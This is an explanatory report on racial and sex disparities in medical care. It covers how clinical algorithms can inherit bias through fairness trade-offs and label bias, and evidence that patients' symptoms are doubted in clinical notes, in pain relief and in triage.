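# Unequal medical care, patients' reported symptoms, and whether clinical algorithms reduce or entrench the gap

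## Clinical risk scores, and what counts as a disparity

Clinical algorithms are rules or computer programs that turn information about a patient into a number, a category or a piece of advice. Hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse, insurers to choose members for extra nursing help, and doctors to estimate how well a kidney is working. Developers build most of the newer ones from records of past medical care, which in the United States has differed by race and ethnicity even among people with the same illness and insurance. A tool built from these records may repeat that inequality, but it may also direct care to people whom doctors have overlooked if its developers choose well what it predicts.

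In 2021 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US federal body, asked the health sector which algorithms it used and what good or harm they did. Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, analysed the 42 replies. Respondents named 18 algorithms, and one insurer described using them in "almost every aspect" of its business. Some respondents thought a tool could be biased whether or not it used race as an input, and they reported that most patients do not know the tools exist. Because there were only 42 respondents, all volunteers, their replies cannot be used to estimate how common bias is, but they listed a wide range of uses.

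### Difference, need and disparity

One group of patients may get fewer heart operations than another because fewer of them have the disease that calls for the operation, or because more of them turn it down. Neither reason is unfair on its face, so researchers need a word for the part of the gap that such reasons don't explain.

Much later work starts from the definition of disparity in *Unequal Treatment*, a report that the US Congress requested and the National Academies' Institute of Medicine published in 2003. *Unequal Treatment* divides the total difference in care between two groups into parts. Clinical need and patients' preferences explain some of the difference, and the report counts only the rest as a disparity. That remainder comes from the way health systems and their rules operate, and from discrimination, in which the committee included bias, stereotyping and uncertainty. It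 included uncertainty because a doctor who has trouble reading a patient's symptoms falls back on prior expectations about patients of that kind, and the treatment then fits the patient less well, even if the doctor has no ill will.

The committee also counted a choice as a preference only if the patient had a full and accurate understanding of the options, so a woman's refusal of surgery that nobody properly explained to her would not count. In any case, the National Academies found that minority patients refuse treatment only slightly more often than white patients, and the difference is too small to explain the gaps in care.

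It is less clear whether differences in care due to income should count as a disparity. The 2003 definition excludes "access-related factors" such as insurance and the ability to pay, but statisticians applying it have tended to include the effects of income. Choi (2024), in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, illustrates why with data on 5,380 intensive care patients, some of whom had a right heart catheter, a tube that measures pressures inside the heart. Black patients were 1.86 percentage points less likely to get one. White patients tended to have lower blood pressure, which is a clinical reason for the procedure, so an analyst should adjust for it. White patients also had higher incomes and more private insurance. Adjusting for those too would remove one of the ways race affects care from the estimate, so Choi's method adjusts for health but not for income, schooling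 or insurance.

Under the wider definition, a disparity is any difference in care or outcome between groups that differences in medical need or patients' preferences do not explain. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) applied this definition to mental health care and found larger disparities for Black and Latino patients than competing methods did, because it includes the part of the gap that arises through factors such as income. This definition seems better for judging a tool trained on medical records, since the records reflect the effects of poverty however an analyst classifies them.

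Need here means how ill a patient is and how much care the illness calls for, not how much care the patient received or what anyone paid for it. Equal need does not always call for identical treatment. The National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), which found that the problem had persisted for two decades, points out that patients with the same diagnosis can respond differently and require different things. Its committee mostly preferred the word "inequities", to stress that the differences are avoidable and unjust.

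### Kinds of clinical tool

The simplest tools are formulas that a nurse could work out on paper. Several used on hospital wards, including the National Early Warning Score, add up points for an abnormal pulse, temperature or breathing rate. *Prediction of Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Adult Patients with Hematologic Malignancies* notes that these scores rely heavily on vital signs and an assessment of the patient's mental state. Some formulas for other purposes, also simple enough to work out by hand, include a term for the patient's race.

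A machine-learned risk score does a similar job with many more inputs, which software weights using past cases. Kaiser Permanente, a large American insurer and hospital operator, runs one called the Advance Alert Monitor, which uses 99 variables from the patient's electronic record.

Image models take an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin and return the probability of a disease. Their builders supply many images, each labelled with a diagnosis, and the software finds patterns that separate one diagnosis from another, without a written description of what a tumour looks like.

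Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the newest of these tools and produce text after training on very large amounts of writing. A doctor can type in a case and ask what might be wrong, but the answer is usually prose without a score, which makes errors harder to count. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals were early adopters of generative AI in their records systems, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that doctors' use of AI had surged over the year, and that many used it to review medical literature and make clinical decisions.

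### One patient, from inputs to service

A hypothetical 64-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia, on a ward that uses a machine-learning score to predict which patients will deteriorate.

The inputs are the age, blood pressure, oxygen level, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses in her record. Someone had to measure or write down each of these. During the night she told a nurse that she felt much worse than the day before, but a score built mainly on vital signs gives that remark little or no weight.

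The tool's builders took the records of many past patients and labeled each one by whether the patient went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest within the next day. The software then searched for the combination of inputs that best reproduced those labels. Doctors want to know whether a patient's body is failing, but databases don't record that directly, so the builders used a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Transfer to intensive care is a reasonable proxy, though it also depends on whether a bed was free and whether a doctor took the patient's condition seriously enough to order the move.

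Her score is 0.12, meaning that about 12 in 100 patients like her would go on to deteriorate. This is above the hospital's threshold of 0.08, so the system raises an alert. The hospital chose that threshold; it isn't a medical standard, and a hospital with more nurses could handle the extra alerts from a lower one.

The alert helps her only if somebody acts on it. The systematic review *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* describes how, in Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in northern California, a team of nurses monitors the alerts remotely and the hospitals' rapid response teams follow a standard procedure. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a simpler arrangement in two ward areas of a British hospital, where a monitoring system sent abnormal vital signs straight to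 a rapid response team. With the system in place, notifications rose from 405 to 524, more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. The extra treatment may have saved lives, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else on the wards changed.

### Calibration and the two kinds of error

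One way to check whether such a score works equally well for, say, Black and white patients is to test its calibration within groups. Among patients given a score of 0.12, about 12% should deteriorate, and this should hold for Black patients and white patients separately. If it doesn't, the same score corresponds to different risks in the two groups, and a doctor who knows this has a reason to treat Black and white patients with the same score differently.

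Other tests begin with the threshold, which sorts everyone into flagged and not flagged:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients who stayed well whom the tool flagged anyway.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients who did become ill whom the tool failed to flag.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who did become ill.

PPV resembles calibration, but a calibrated score can still have a different PPV in each group. Calibration compares patients with the same score, while PPV averages over everyone above the threshold, and one group may have more patients far above it.

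These measures cannot all be equal across groups that fall ill at different rates. The argument comes from a dispute over COMPAS, a score used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The company behind the score replied that a high rating was equally likely to be right for either group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct. The paper also showed that, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended and 39% of the white defendants did, the company's result made some imbalance of the kind ProPublica reported unavoidable.

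The algebra is short. Let p be the share of a group who are ill. The tool flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Divide the wrong flags by the share of the group who are well, 1 − p, and the result is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but a different p, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 patients:

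| | 20% are ill | 40% are ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients | 200 | 400 |
| Ill and flagged | 140 | 280 |
| Ill and not flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Well but flagged | about 93 | about 187 |
| False positive rate | 93 of 800, or 12% | 187 of 600, or 31% |

The hospital can choose which measure differs between the groups. If it requires a 12% false positive rate in both groups and keeps the PPV at 0.6, the tool must miss nearly three quarters of the ill patients in the second group, up from 30%. Or the hospital can equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ, in which case a flag is right 60% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second. Chouldechova thinks this second option may be best in some cases, and notes that setting a different threshold for each group is one way to achieve it. The drawback is that two patients with the same score may get different treatment because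 of the group they belong to.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result that does not depend on any threshold. They considered three conditions, which were calibration within groups, the same average score among the ill of each group, and the same average score among the well. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of illness. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of illness. The theorem also covers human judgement, so doctors estimating the risks without software would face the same conflict.

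Which unequal error rate matters depends on what a flag leads to. In the courts, a flag can lead to a harsher penalty, which harms people who are wrongly flagged. On the pneumonia ward, it leads to a visit from a nurse, so the patients who lose out are the ill ones the tool does not flag, and a higher false positive rate mostly means some unnecessary visits. If a flag marked suspected drug misuse and led a doctor to withhold painkillers, it would again harm people who were wrongly flagged.

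### When the label is wrong

All of these measures compare the score with the recorded outcome. Chouldechova acknowledges that the courts' data show who was caught rather than who reoffended, so a fairness test built on those data can mislead if the police catch one group more often.

Medical records have the same problem. Two groups of 1,000 patients might each include 300 ill people, of whom doctors diagnose 270 in one group and 180 in the other, perhaps because they believed fewer of the second group's complaints or ordered fewer tests for its patients. A tool trained on these diagnoses will tend to give the second group lower scores, and a calibration check against the same diagnoses will not reveal this bias. The audit counts the second group's 120 undiagnosed people as healthy, so each one the tool fails to flag is scored as a correct result. Even the difference in illness rates that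 the algebra takes as given, 27% versus 18% here, would result from the doctors' behaviour.

Statisticians call this label bias, meaning that the label differs from what it is meant to measure by different amounts in different groups. A tool can pass every fairness test that is mathematically possible to pass and still be unfair in this way. The best-known case is a widely used score that predicted the cost of care instead of illness.

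People who accept all of this still disagree about what it implies. Critics hold that tools trained on unequal care entrench disparities, because they repeat old patterns across whole health systems and make those patterns seem more authoritative by expressing them as numbers. Others hold that tools can reduce disparities, because developers can measure a tool's errors and change the outcome it is trained to predict, which is hard to do with a doctor's intuition. Still others think that nurses, beds and appointments matter more to patients than the score does.

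## Evidence that some patients' accounts of their symptoms are believed less

In the earlier example, a tool missed 120 ill people because doctors had believed fewer of one group's complaints. Researchers cannot easily observe whether this happens in practice, because consultations are private and a doctor who doubts a patient rarely says so. They have mostly relied on the words doctors write in medical notes and on what patients report afterwards.

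### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. A doctor who disbelieves a patient because a blood test contradicts the patient's account has not committed a testimonial injustice, even if the patient turns out to be right. Evidence that doctors doubt one group more is therefore not enough to show testimonial injustice, since the doubt might have another cause.

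Fricker wrote mainly about race and sex, but Kidd and Carel (2016) argue in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* that illness itself attracts this kind of prejudice. Listeners may assume that ill people are too anxious or too absorbed in their condition to describe it accurately. Kidd and Carel mention "the drama queen" as one such stereotype. Short hospital appointments make this worse by leaving little time to hear patients out. They cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits in which doctors first interrupted after 18 seconds on average, and only 17 patients finished their opening statement.

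Kidd and Carel argue that doctors too often judge a patient's credibility from a stereotype instead of from the person in front of them. They don't claim that ill people are always reliable, since dementia, psychosis and some brain injuries make a person's account less trustworthy, and doctors often understand parts of an illness better than the patient does. They also describe a slower harm, in which people who expect disbelief lose confidence and may eventually stop speaking up. A study of medical notes would miss this harm because doctors can't record symptoms that patients don't mention.

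*Medical misogyny* (O'Donovan, Devaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a British case in which a woman it calls Kathy had periods so heavy that she felt too faint to stand. Four medical professionals suggested she was suffering from anxiety. After nine months she pushed for an ultrasound scan, which revealed fibroids (growths in the womb) that needed surgery. She was also anaemic. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a clear case of testimonial injustice, rooted in a stereotype of ill women as anxious and emotional. The professionals were certainly wrong, but one case cannot show that prejudice was the reason. Researchers need to compare many patients from different groups to show that.

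### Credibility language in 13 million notes

In the largest comparison of this kind, *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) analysed 13,065,081 notes from a health system in the mid-Atlantic United States. The notes, which 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1,537,587 patients between 2016 and 2023, came from emergency medicine, internal medicine, surgery, and obstetrics and gynaecology.

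The researchers looked for credibility language, meaning words that cast doubt on what the patient said or vouch for it. Doctors can cast doubt on a patient's sincerity by writing that the patient "claims" or "insists" something, or is "adamant" about it, or by mentioning malingering or drug-seeking. They can also cast doubt on a patient's competence, usually by calling the patient a "poor historian", medical jargon for someone who gives a confused or incomplete account. Doctors praise competence with the phrase "good historian", but they have no customary phrase for praising honesty, so the researchers could measure support only for competence.

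A simple word search would have made many mistakes. "He insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on the patient, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" only makes him sound demanding. The team therefore took more than 10,000 excerpts containing stigmatising terms from two health systems, including 2,337 with credibility terms, and at least two people read and coded each one. The readers agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team then trained a language model designed for clinical text on 70% of the excerpts, refined it on 20% and tested it on 10%. The model classified 92% of excerpts correctly. Its F1 score, a stricter measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 out of 1, so it handled some terms noticeably less well than others.

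Only 0.82% of notes contained a term that undermined the patient's credibility, and 0.26% contained one that supported it. The table gives the odds of each kind of language compared with notes about white patients, where 1 means no difference. Beach and colleagues adjusted these odds for the patient's age, gender, insurance, use of an interpreter, and diagnoses of substance use disorder or severe mental illness, and for the hospital department and type of clinician.

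| Language in the note | Black patients | Hispanic patients | Asian patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any undermining term | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Questions sincerity | 1.16 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Questions competence | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Supports competence | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

Undermining terms are so rare that the odds of finding one in a note are almost the same as the probability. If 8 in every 1,000 notes about white patients contained such a term, about 10 in 1,000 notes about similar Black patients would. The difference is small in absolute terms, but with so many notes it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

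The results differed for other minority groups. Doctors questioned sincerity less often in notes about Asian patients than in notes about white patients, and more often called the patient a good historian. Beach and colleagues suggest that doctors may expect less of patients they see as foreign and so remark on it when one gives a clear account. Compared with white patients, Hispanic patients faced fewer doubts about their sincerity but more about their competence. Language barriers among older patients may explain the doubts about competence, although the adjustment for interpreters should have removed some of that effect. Both explanations are guesses that the data cannot test.

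Every undermining term was more common in notes about Black patients than in those about everyone else, except "drug-seeking" and "narcotic-seeking", which were less common. Beach and colleagues suspect that doctors know the racial stereotype behind these phrases and avoid them. If so, doctors can change their wording when they are aware of a problem, but the absence of these terms is weak evidence that a doctor had no doubts.

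### Everyday words of doubt

Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, used a much broader definition of doubt. They searched 54,936 admission notes from three hospitals in the north-eastern United States for 13 terms. A few, such as "claims" and "believes", signal how certain the writer is. Most only attribute a statement to the patient, as in "she reports taking all her medications" rather than "she took all her medications". By this definition, 71.0% of notes contained doubt, and notes about Black patients had 1.21 times the odds of containing it.

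That ratio means something different here because the words are so common. If 70% of notes about white patients contained one of the terms, odds 1.21 times as high would mean that about 74% of notes about Black patients did. "Denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42% of all notes, and it seems a stretch to read "denies chest pain" as disbelief. Lee and colleagues concede that doctors have written this way for nearly 200 years and that the words may not reflect their attitudes. Beach and colleagues left such terms out for the same reason.

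Still, a custom that doctors applied equally to everyone would not produce a racial gap. Lee and colleagues counted words like "a" and "the" to check whether notes about Black patients were written differently in general, and found no difference. The gap also remained after they adjusted for note length. For the more pointed words alone, "claims" and "believes", the odds of use were 1.27 times as high for Black patients, close to the result in the larger study.

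The analysis did not adjust for whether patients arrived through the emergency department or for a planned admission. Emergency notes probably contain more symptoms to attribute to the patient, so the type of admission could explain part of the gap. Among patients in intensive care, though, the gap was about the same, at 1.22.

### How much the notes prove

An obvious objection to the larger study is that fewer than 1 in 100 notes contained the language. Beach and colleagues reply that they counted only the most explicit terms, which are "the tip of an iceberg". They had earlier found that subtler forms of doubt, such as putting a patient's words in quotation marks, were also more common in notes about Black patients. The reply is reasonable, though nobody has measured how much of this subtler language the count missed. Patients also accumulate notes, eight or nine on average in these data,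 and a phrase like "poor historian" stays in the record for later doctors to read. Still, even if every undermining note had belonged to a different patient, only about 7% of patients would have had one.

Confounding is harder to dismiss. When Beach and colleagues adjusted only for age, gender, insurance and interpreter use, notes about Black patients had 31% higher odds of containing doubts about the patient's sincerity. The figure fell to 16% once they also adjusted for substance use, mental illness, department and type of clinician, and adjusting for a factor nobody recorded might shrink it further. The same adjustments reduced the gap in language about competence from 66% to 50%, so an unrecorded factor would have to be much stronger to explain the rest of that gap.

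The adjustments may also remove some of the bias the researchers were looking for. A diagnosis of substance use disorder is itself a doctor's judgement, and if doctors make it more readily for Black patients, adjusting for it hides part of that bias. Adjusting for insurance has the problem that Choi described for heart catheters, because insurance is one of the ways race affects care. On balance, the 1.50 for competence looks reliable, while the true figure for sincerity could be somewhat higher than 1.16 or show almost no difference.

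Neither team could check whether the patients were right. Patients in one group may have given inconsistent accounts more often, which would justify some of the doubt. Beach and colleagues say they cannot call any individual clinician biased for using one of these words, and doctors sometimes need to record that a history is unreliable. Their concern is the pattern across the population. They also point out that "poor historian" may describe a doctor who failed to take a good history. Doctors who communicate badly with Black patients give them worse care, but this is a different fault from disbelieving them, and it is impossible to tell from the notes which occurred. Beach and colleagues would prefer doctors to write "patient unable to provide a complete history", which describes what happened with less blame.

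Beach and colleagues cite an experiment by Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues, *Do Words Matter?* (2018), as evidence that stigmatising language in a note can change the attitudes and decisions of the clinicians who read it. This makes it plausible that one doctor's doubt passes to the next. The effect of milder words is less clear. Doctors may have read "denies" so often that they don't notice it, and Lee and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether "reports" or "denies" conveys any doubt to the next reader.

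### Symptoms attributed to the mind

A doctor may accept that a patient feels ill and still reject the patient's view that something is physically wrong. This can easily happen with autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, because they often begin with tiredness, pain or low mood, and some have no definitive test.

Sloan, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Sex and disease differences in patients' diagnostic experiences in autoimmune diseases*, asked 6,607 people with autoimmune diseases what doctors had told them before the correct diagnosis. According to Ellery (2026), in *1 in 3 women with an autoimmune disease*, 43.3% of women and 32.7% of men said a doctor had attributed their symptoms to a mental health condition such as anxiety or depression. A doctor had told 33.9% of women and 21.5% of men that their physical symptoms were psychosomatic, meaning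 caused or worsened by psychological factors.

The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, type of disease, continent and household finances. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Females with autoimmune diseases 'less likely to be believed' than males* (2026) describes women as almost 50% more likely than men to report a psychiatric misdiagnosis and nearly 75% more likely to report a psychosomatic one. These figures appear to compare odds. Before adjustment, women's rates were about a third higher than men's for psychiatric misdiagnoses and a little under 60% higher for psychosomatic ones.

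The most common reported time from first symptoms to diagnosis was under three months for men and one to two years for women.

The best evidence against a simple reporting effect is that men were slightly more likely than women to report a misdiagnosis with a different *physical* disease (48% against 44%), although Ellery notes that the difference was not statistically significant. If women were just more likely to remember or complain about mistakes, they should have reported more of every kind.

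However, women in the survey reported more additional diagnoses, such as anxiety, and the researchers accept that this could explain part of the gap. Some may have had anxiety as well as an autoimmune disease, and lupus can affect the brain directly, so a psychiatric diagnosis may have been correct but incomplete. The sample was also 88% white and 91% female, which leaves only about 600 men for comparison.

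Everyone in the survey had eventually received an autoimmune diagnosis, so a purely psychological explanation of their symptoms would have been incomplete. But the survey leaves out people with tiredness and low mood whose doctors correctly suspected depression, so it doesn't show how often that suspicion is mistaken. It also leaves out people whose autoimmune disease is still undiagnosed, some of whom may have had the worst experiences.

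Studies based on medical records can avoid relying on patients' memories, but the available example is small. *Myasthenia gravis* analyzed diagnostic delay in 131 patients at a Brazilian hospital who had that disease, an autoimmune condition that weakens the muscles. Women had 1.14 times men's odds of waiting a year or more for a diagnosis, but the margin of error ran from 0.52 to 2.49, which is consistent with no difference between the sexes and also with women having double the odds. The link with age was clearer, as people who were younger when their symptoms began were more likely to face a long delay. Anxiety disorder was the most common earlier misdiagnosis.

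### Surveys of feeling dismissed

Broader surveys suggest that such experiences are common. In September 2026, the polling company Gallup and Pivotal, a group of organisations that Melinda French Gates founded to advance women and young people, published a survey of Americans' health care experiences over the previous five years. In Pivotal's *More Than Half of U.S. Women Report Negative Healthcare Experiences* (2026), 51% of women reported at least one of four bad experiences, compared with 39% of men. Among women, 34% said a provider had minimised or dismissed their symptoms or pain, and 33% said they had been misdiagnosed or could not get a diagnosis.

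The 12-point gap doesn't measure how much less doctors believe women. The four experiences include conflicting recommendations, which may have nothing to do with belief. People who see doctors more often also have more chances of a bad visit, and women see doctors about pregnancy, contraception and menopause. A fairer comparison would count dismissals per visit among men and women with similar complaints. Expectations also matter, because hearing "your tests are normal" may reassure one patient and make another feel dismissed.

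British inquiries have similar limits. O'Donovan and colleagues examined seven reports on women's health care published between 2020 and 2024 and repeatedly found failures to listen. One report, a survey of Black women's maternity care, described staff making racial assumptions about how much pain the women could tolerate. But O'Donovan and colleagues chose reports that had attracted public and political attention, and several of the inquiries began because something had already gone badly wrong. The reports show that dismissal can contribute to serious harm, including deaths, but not how often it happens to women or to men.

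Surveys do measure patients' experience of the encounter well, and that experience matters even when the doctor was right, because someone who feels disbelieved may put off the next appointment or say less at it. In an earlier study, Sloan and colleagues (2025) used data from two groups of 1,543 and 1,853 patients with autoimmune rheumatic diseases. Those who reported a psychosomatic or psychiatric misdiagnosis had more depression and anxiety, according to the University of Cambridge. One patient recalled, "One doctor told me I was making myself feel pain." The misdiagnosis may have caused some of the distress, but doctors may also have been quicker to suggest a psychological cause to people who were already depressed.

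In another study that Sloan led, clinicians ranked patients' views as the least important evidence in diagnosis, as King's College London's *Time to move on from doctor knows best* reported. Of the 676 patients in that study, 46% said that doctors had never or rarely asked for their own assessment of their disease, according to the University of Cambridge. These findings do not show a difference between groups of patients, and some patients described very good experiences. But they mean that patients' views often never reach the notes, where a later doctor, or a tool trained on the notes, could use them.

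## Evidence of unequal care for the same complaint

Some medical notes suggest that doctors doubt patients' accounts, but this doubt may not lead to worse care. To find out whether it does, researchers compare the care that different groups receive after reporting the same symptom. Pain is useful to study because no test measures it. Staff ask the patient to rate it from 0 to 10, record the number, and then decide how much treatment to give.

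### Pain relief for women and men

*Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits and colleagues, 2024) examined 21,851 discharge notes for patients who went to emergency departments in pain. Doctors prescribed pain relief to 47% of men and 38% of women in Israel, and to 31% of men and 26% of women in the United States, according to King's College London's *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men* (2024). The gap appeared at every pain score and every age, and with both male and female doctors. It remained after the researchers adjusted for many features of the patient, the doctor and the department. Nurses were 10% less likely to record a woman's pain score than a man's.

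Women and men may still have had different conditions, so the team also ran an experiment. They gave 109 nurses a short description of a patient who rated their back pain 9 out of 10. According to Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024), the descriptions differed only in whether the patient was a woman or a man. Nurses who read about a woman judged the pain to be less intense than those who read about a man. A different illness can't explain this result, though judging pain from a written description is not the same as treating a patient.

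One of the researchers told Ynetnews that the gap in prescriptions was minimal for clear injuries such as a broken hand, and that the problem lay with complaints whose cause a doctor cannot see. One would expect this if doctors believe women less, because a headache leaves more to the doctor's judgement than a fracture does. But headaches and stomach pains also have many causes that call for different drugs, so comparisons between men and women are less exact for these complaints.

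*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a larger German study of 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, found a smaller gap. Men and women had the same average initial pain score, 4.94, but doctors gave opioids (strong painkillers such as morphine) to 57.1% of the men and 50.0% of the women, so women's odds of getting an opioid were about 0.75 times men's. However, more of the men had injuries, and doctors gave opioids much more readily for injuries than for illnesses. Adjusting for this and for age, severity and the doctor's sex raised the ratio to 0.905. At that ratio, if 57% of men received an opioid, about 55% of comparable women would.

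By the end of the missions, women's pain scores were about the same as men's, even though the women had received fewer drugs. Schmidt and colleagues could not rule out that the women needed less medication or that the crews recorded their scores less carefully.

Studies of waiting times mostly find that women wait longer than men for pain relief. In *Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, women waited a median of 16 minutes longer for their first dose, although the two groups had similar pain scores. *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain* found that women waited 13% longer in the emergency department after adjustment. However, it found no difference among younger adults, and ambulance crews gave pain relief to 49.2% of women and 47.7% of men. Schmidt and colleagues also cite emergency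 department studies that found no gap, or more pain relief for women. Local routines probably matter, as well as any general stereotype about women.

### Pain relief and race

In the United States, Black patients have received less pain relief than white patients with similar pain. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier study of people with broken limbs, in which emergency staff gave pain relief to 74% of white patients and 57% of Black patients who reported similar pain. Researchers writing in Fortune (2023) analysed more than 200,000 emergency visits for pain between 1999 and 2020. They found that white patients were 26% more likely than Black patients to get an opioid, although the groups did not differ significantly in the type or severity of their pain.

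Physician's Weekly describes an even larger study, of 4.78 million injured people treated by American ambulance crews between 2019 and 2021. Among patients who rated their pain at 7 or more, the odds of getting an opioid or ketamine, another strong painkiller, were 0.53 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. If 30% of white patients received one of these drugs, that ratio would mean about 19% of Black patients did.

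American doctors prescribed too many opioids for much of this period, so part of the gap in opioid prescribing may be white patients getting drugs they would have been better off without. Hoffman and colleagues accept that overprescribing is a problem, but they also cite research that compared treatment with World Health Organization guidelines. Among patients with advanced cancer, 50% of non-minority patients got the pain relief the guidelines recommend, compared with 35% of minority patients.

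Researchers at Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, found that patients' preferences did not explain why Black patients received opioids less often in a trial in several emergency departments. Any part of the gap that did reflect preference would not count as a disparity. HCPLive's *Racial Disparities in Acute Pain Management Not Linked to Treatment Preference* adds that the difference remained even after doctors received more information about each patient. This suggests that uncertainty about the individual patient, one of the causes the National Academies proposed, is not the whole explanation. In *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction*, an analysis of 735 emergency patients with kidney or back pain, 21.8% of Black patients had wanted an opioid and not received one, compared with 15.0% of white patients.

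Patient preference is harder to rule out as an explanation in childbirth, because some women prefer to give birth with little or no pain medication. In *Disparities in Pain Evaluation and Treatment During Labor*, Black women had slightly higher average pain scores than white women (1.83 versus 1.77) but were less likely to get pain medication, after adjustment for age, length of stay, caesarean delivery and pain score. The study did not adjust for how much medication each woman wanted.

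### Triage

In an emergency department, a nurse decides how long each patient can wait before seeing a doctor. More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1, for the most critically ill, to level 5. The nurse assigns the level based on vital signs and personal judgement.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, checked these decisions in 5.3 million adult visits to Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in northern California. They judged each decision by the care the patient went on to receive. If a patient at level 3 went on to need a ventilator or certain critical drugs, they counted the visit as undertriage, meaning the nurse had rated the patient's condition as less urgent than it was. If the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource, such as blood tests or X-rays, they counted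 it as overtriage.

By this measure, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits. Most errors were overtriage. Undertriage, the more dangerous mistake, occurred in only 3.3% of visits. The undertriage rate was 4.0% for Black patients and 3.1% for white patients. After Sax and colleagues adjusted for vital signs, previous illness, neighbourhood poverty and the hospital, Black patients' risk of undertriage was 18.5% higher than white patients'. Hispanic and Asian patients had about the same risk as white patients. Women's risk was 19% lower than men's, the opposite of what the pain studies would suggest.

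But the measure relies on the care patients later received, so unequal care can distort it in the same way as a tool's label. If doctors give women fewer tests and drugs than men with the same illness, a nurse who underrates a woman's illness will look correct. This could explain part of women's apparent advantage. Unequal care could also hide some undertriage of Black patients, and make some of them look overtriaged because their doctors did too little.

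*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* found almost no racial gap in undertriage. Across 74,564 visits for mental and behavioural problems, nurses undertriaged 8.1% of Hispanic, 8.3% of Black and 8.5% of white patients. The rate was 10.4% for families who preferred Spanish and 8.3% for those who preferred English, so language may have mattered more than ethnicity. These are raw rates, not adjusted for how ill the children were.

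### Delays after an abnormal mammogram

In breast cancer, the delay comes after the patient has already had a test. The Commonwealth Fund's *2026 State Health Disparities Report*, which uses data from 2022 to 2024, shows that Black women have regular mammograms at comparatively high rates. Their rates range from 63% in New Hampshire to 96% in Utah, while those for white women range from 68% to 88%. Yet Black women had the highest death rate from breast cancer in 37 of the 40 states with data.

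The Commonwealth Fund attributes this partly to what happens after an abnormal result. Black women are more likely to wait for follow-up tests, and doctors more often find their cancers at a late stage, when treatment is less effective. Cost is a more plausible reason for the wait than doctors' disbelief, since an abnormal scan does not depend on the patient's word. Insurers had to offer the mammogram free, but until January 2026 they could charge for the extra scans or biopsy needed to confirm a cancer. Black women are also less likely to receive the treatment that guidelines recommend, so the death rates do not show how much harm the delay alone causes.

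### Comparing patients within one hospital

National figures can show a racial gap in pain relief even if every hospital treats its own patients equally. For example, one hospital might give pain relief to 70% of patients in pain, regardless of race, while another gives it to 50%, perhaps because it has fewer staff. If most of the white patients live near the first hospital and most of the Black patients live near the second, white patients will get pain relief more often overall.

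| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White patients who get pain relief | 560 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 66% |
| Black patients who get pain relief | 140 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 54% |

Researchers separate the two sources of the gap by comparing Black and white patients within each hospital and averaging the differences, usually with a statistical model that has a separate term for each hospital. In this example, the average difference within hospitals is zero, so the whole 12-point gap comes from differences between hospitals. It is still a disparity, but training staff to treat Black and white patients alike would not reduce it, while adding nurses at Hospital B might.

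Sax and colleagues included such a term, so their 18.5% describes differences within hospitals. They also found that undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals, even within a single organisation. Broad scorecards can't separate differences within hospitals from differences between them. AJMC's *Potential Expiration of Tax Credits and Medicaid Unwinding Threaten Progress* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Fund's overall score for Massachusetts, which combines access, quality and health outcomes, is 99 for white residents, 76 for Hispanic residents and 58 for Black residents. Those scores reflect who has insurance and where people live, as well as how doctors treat them.

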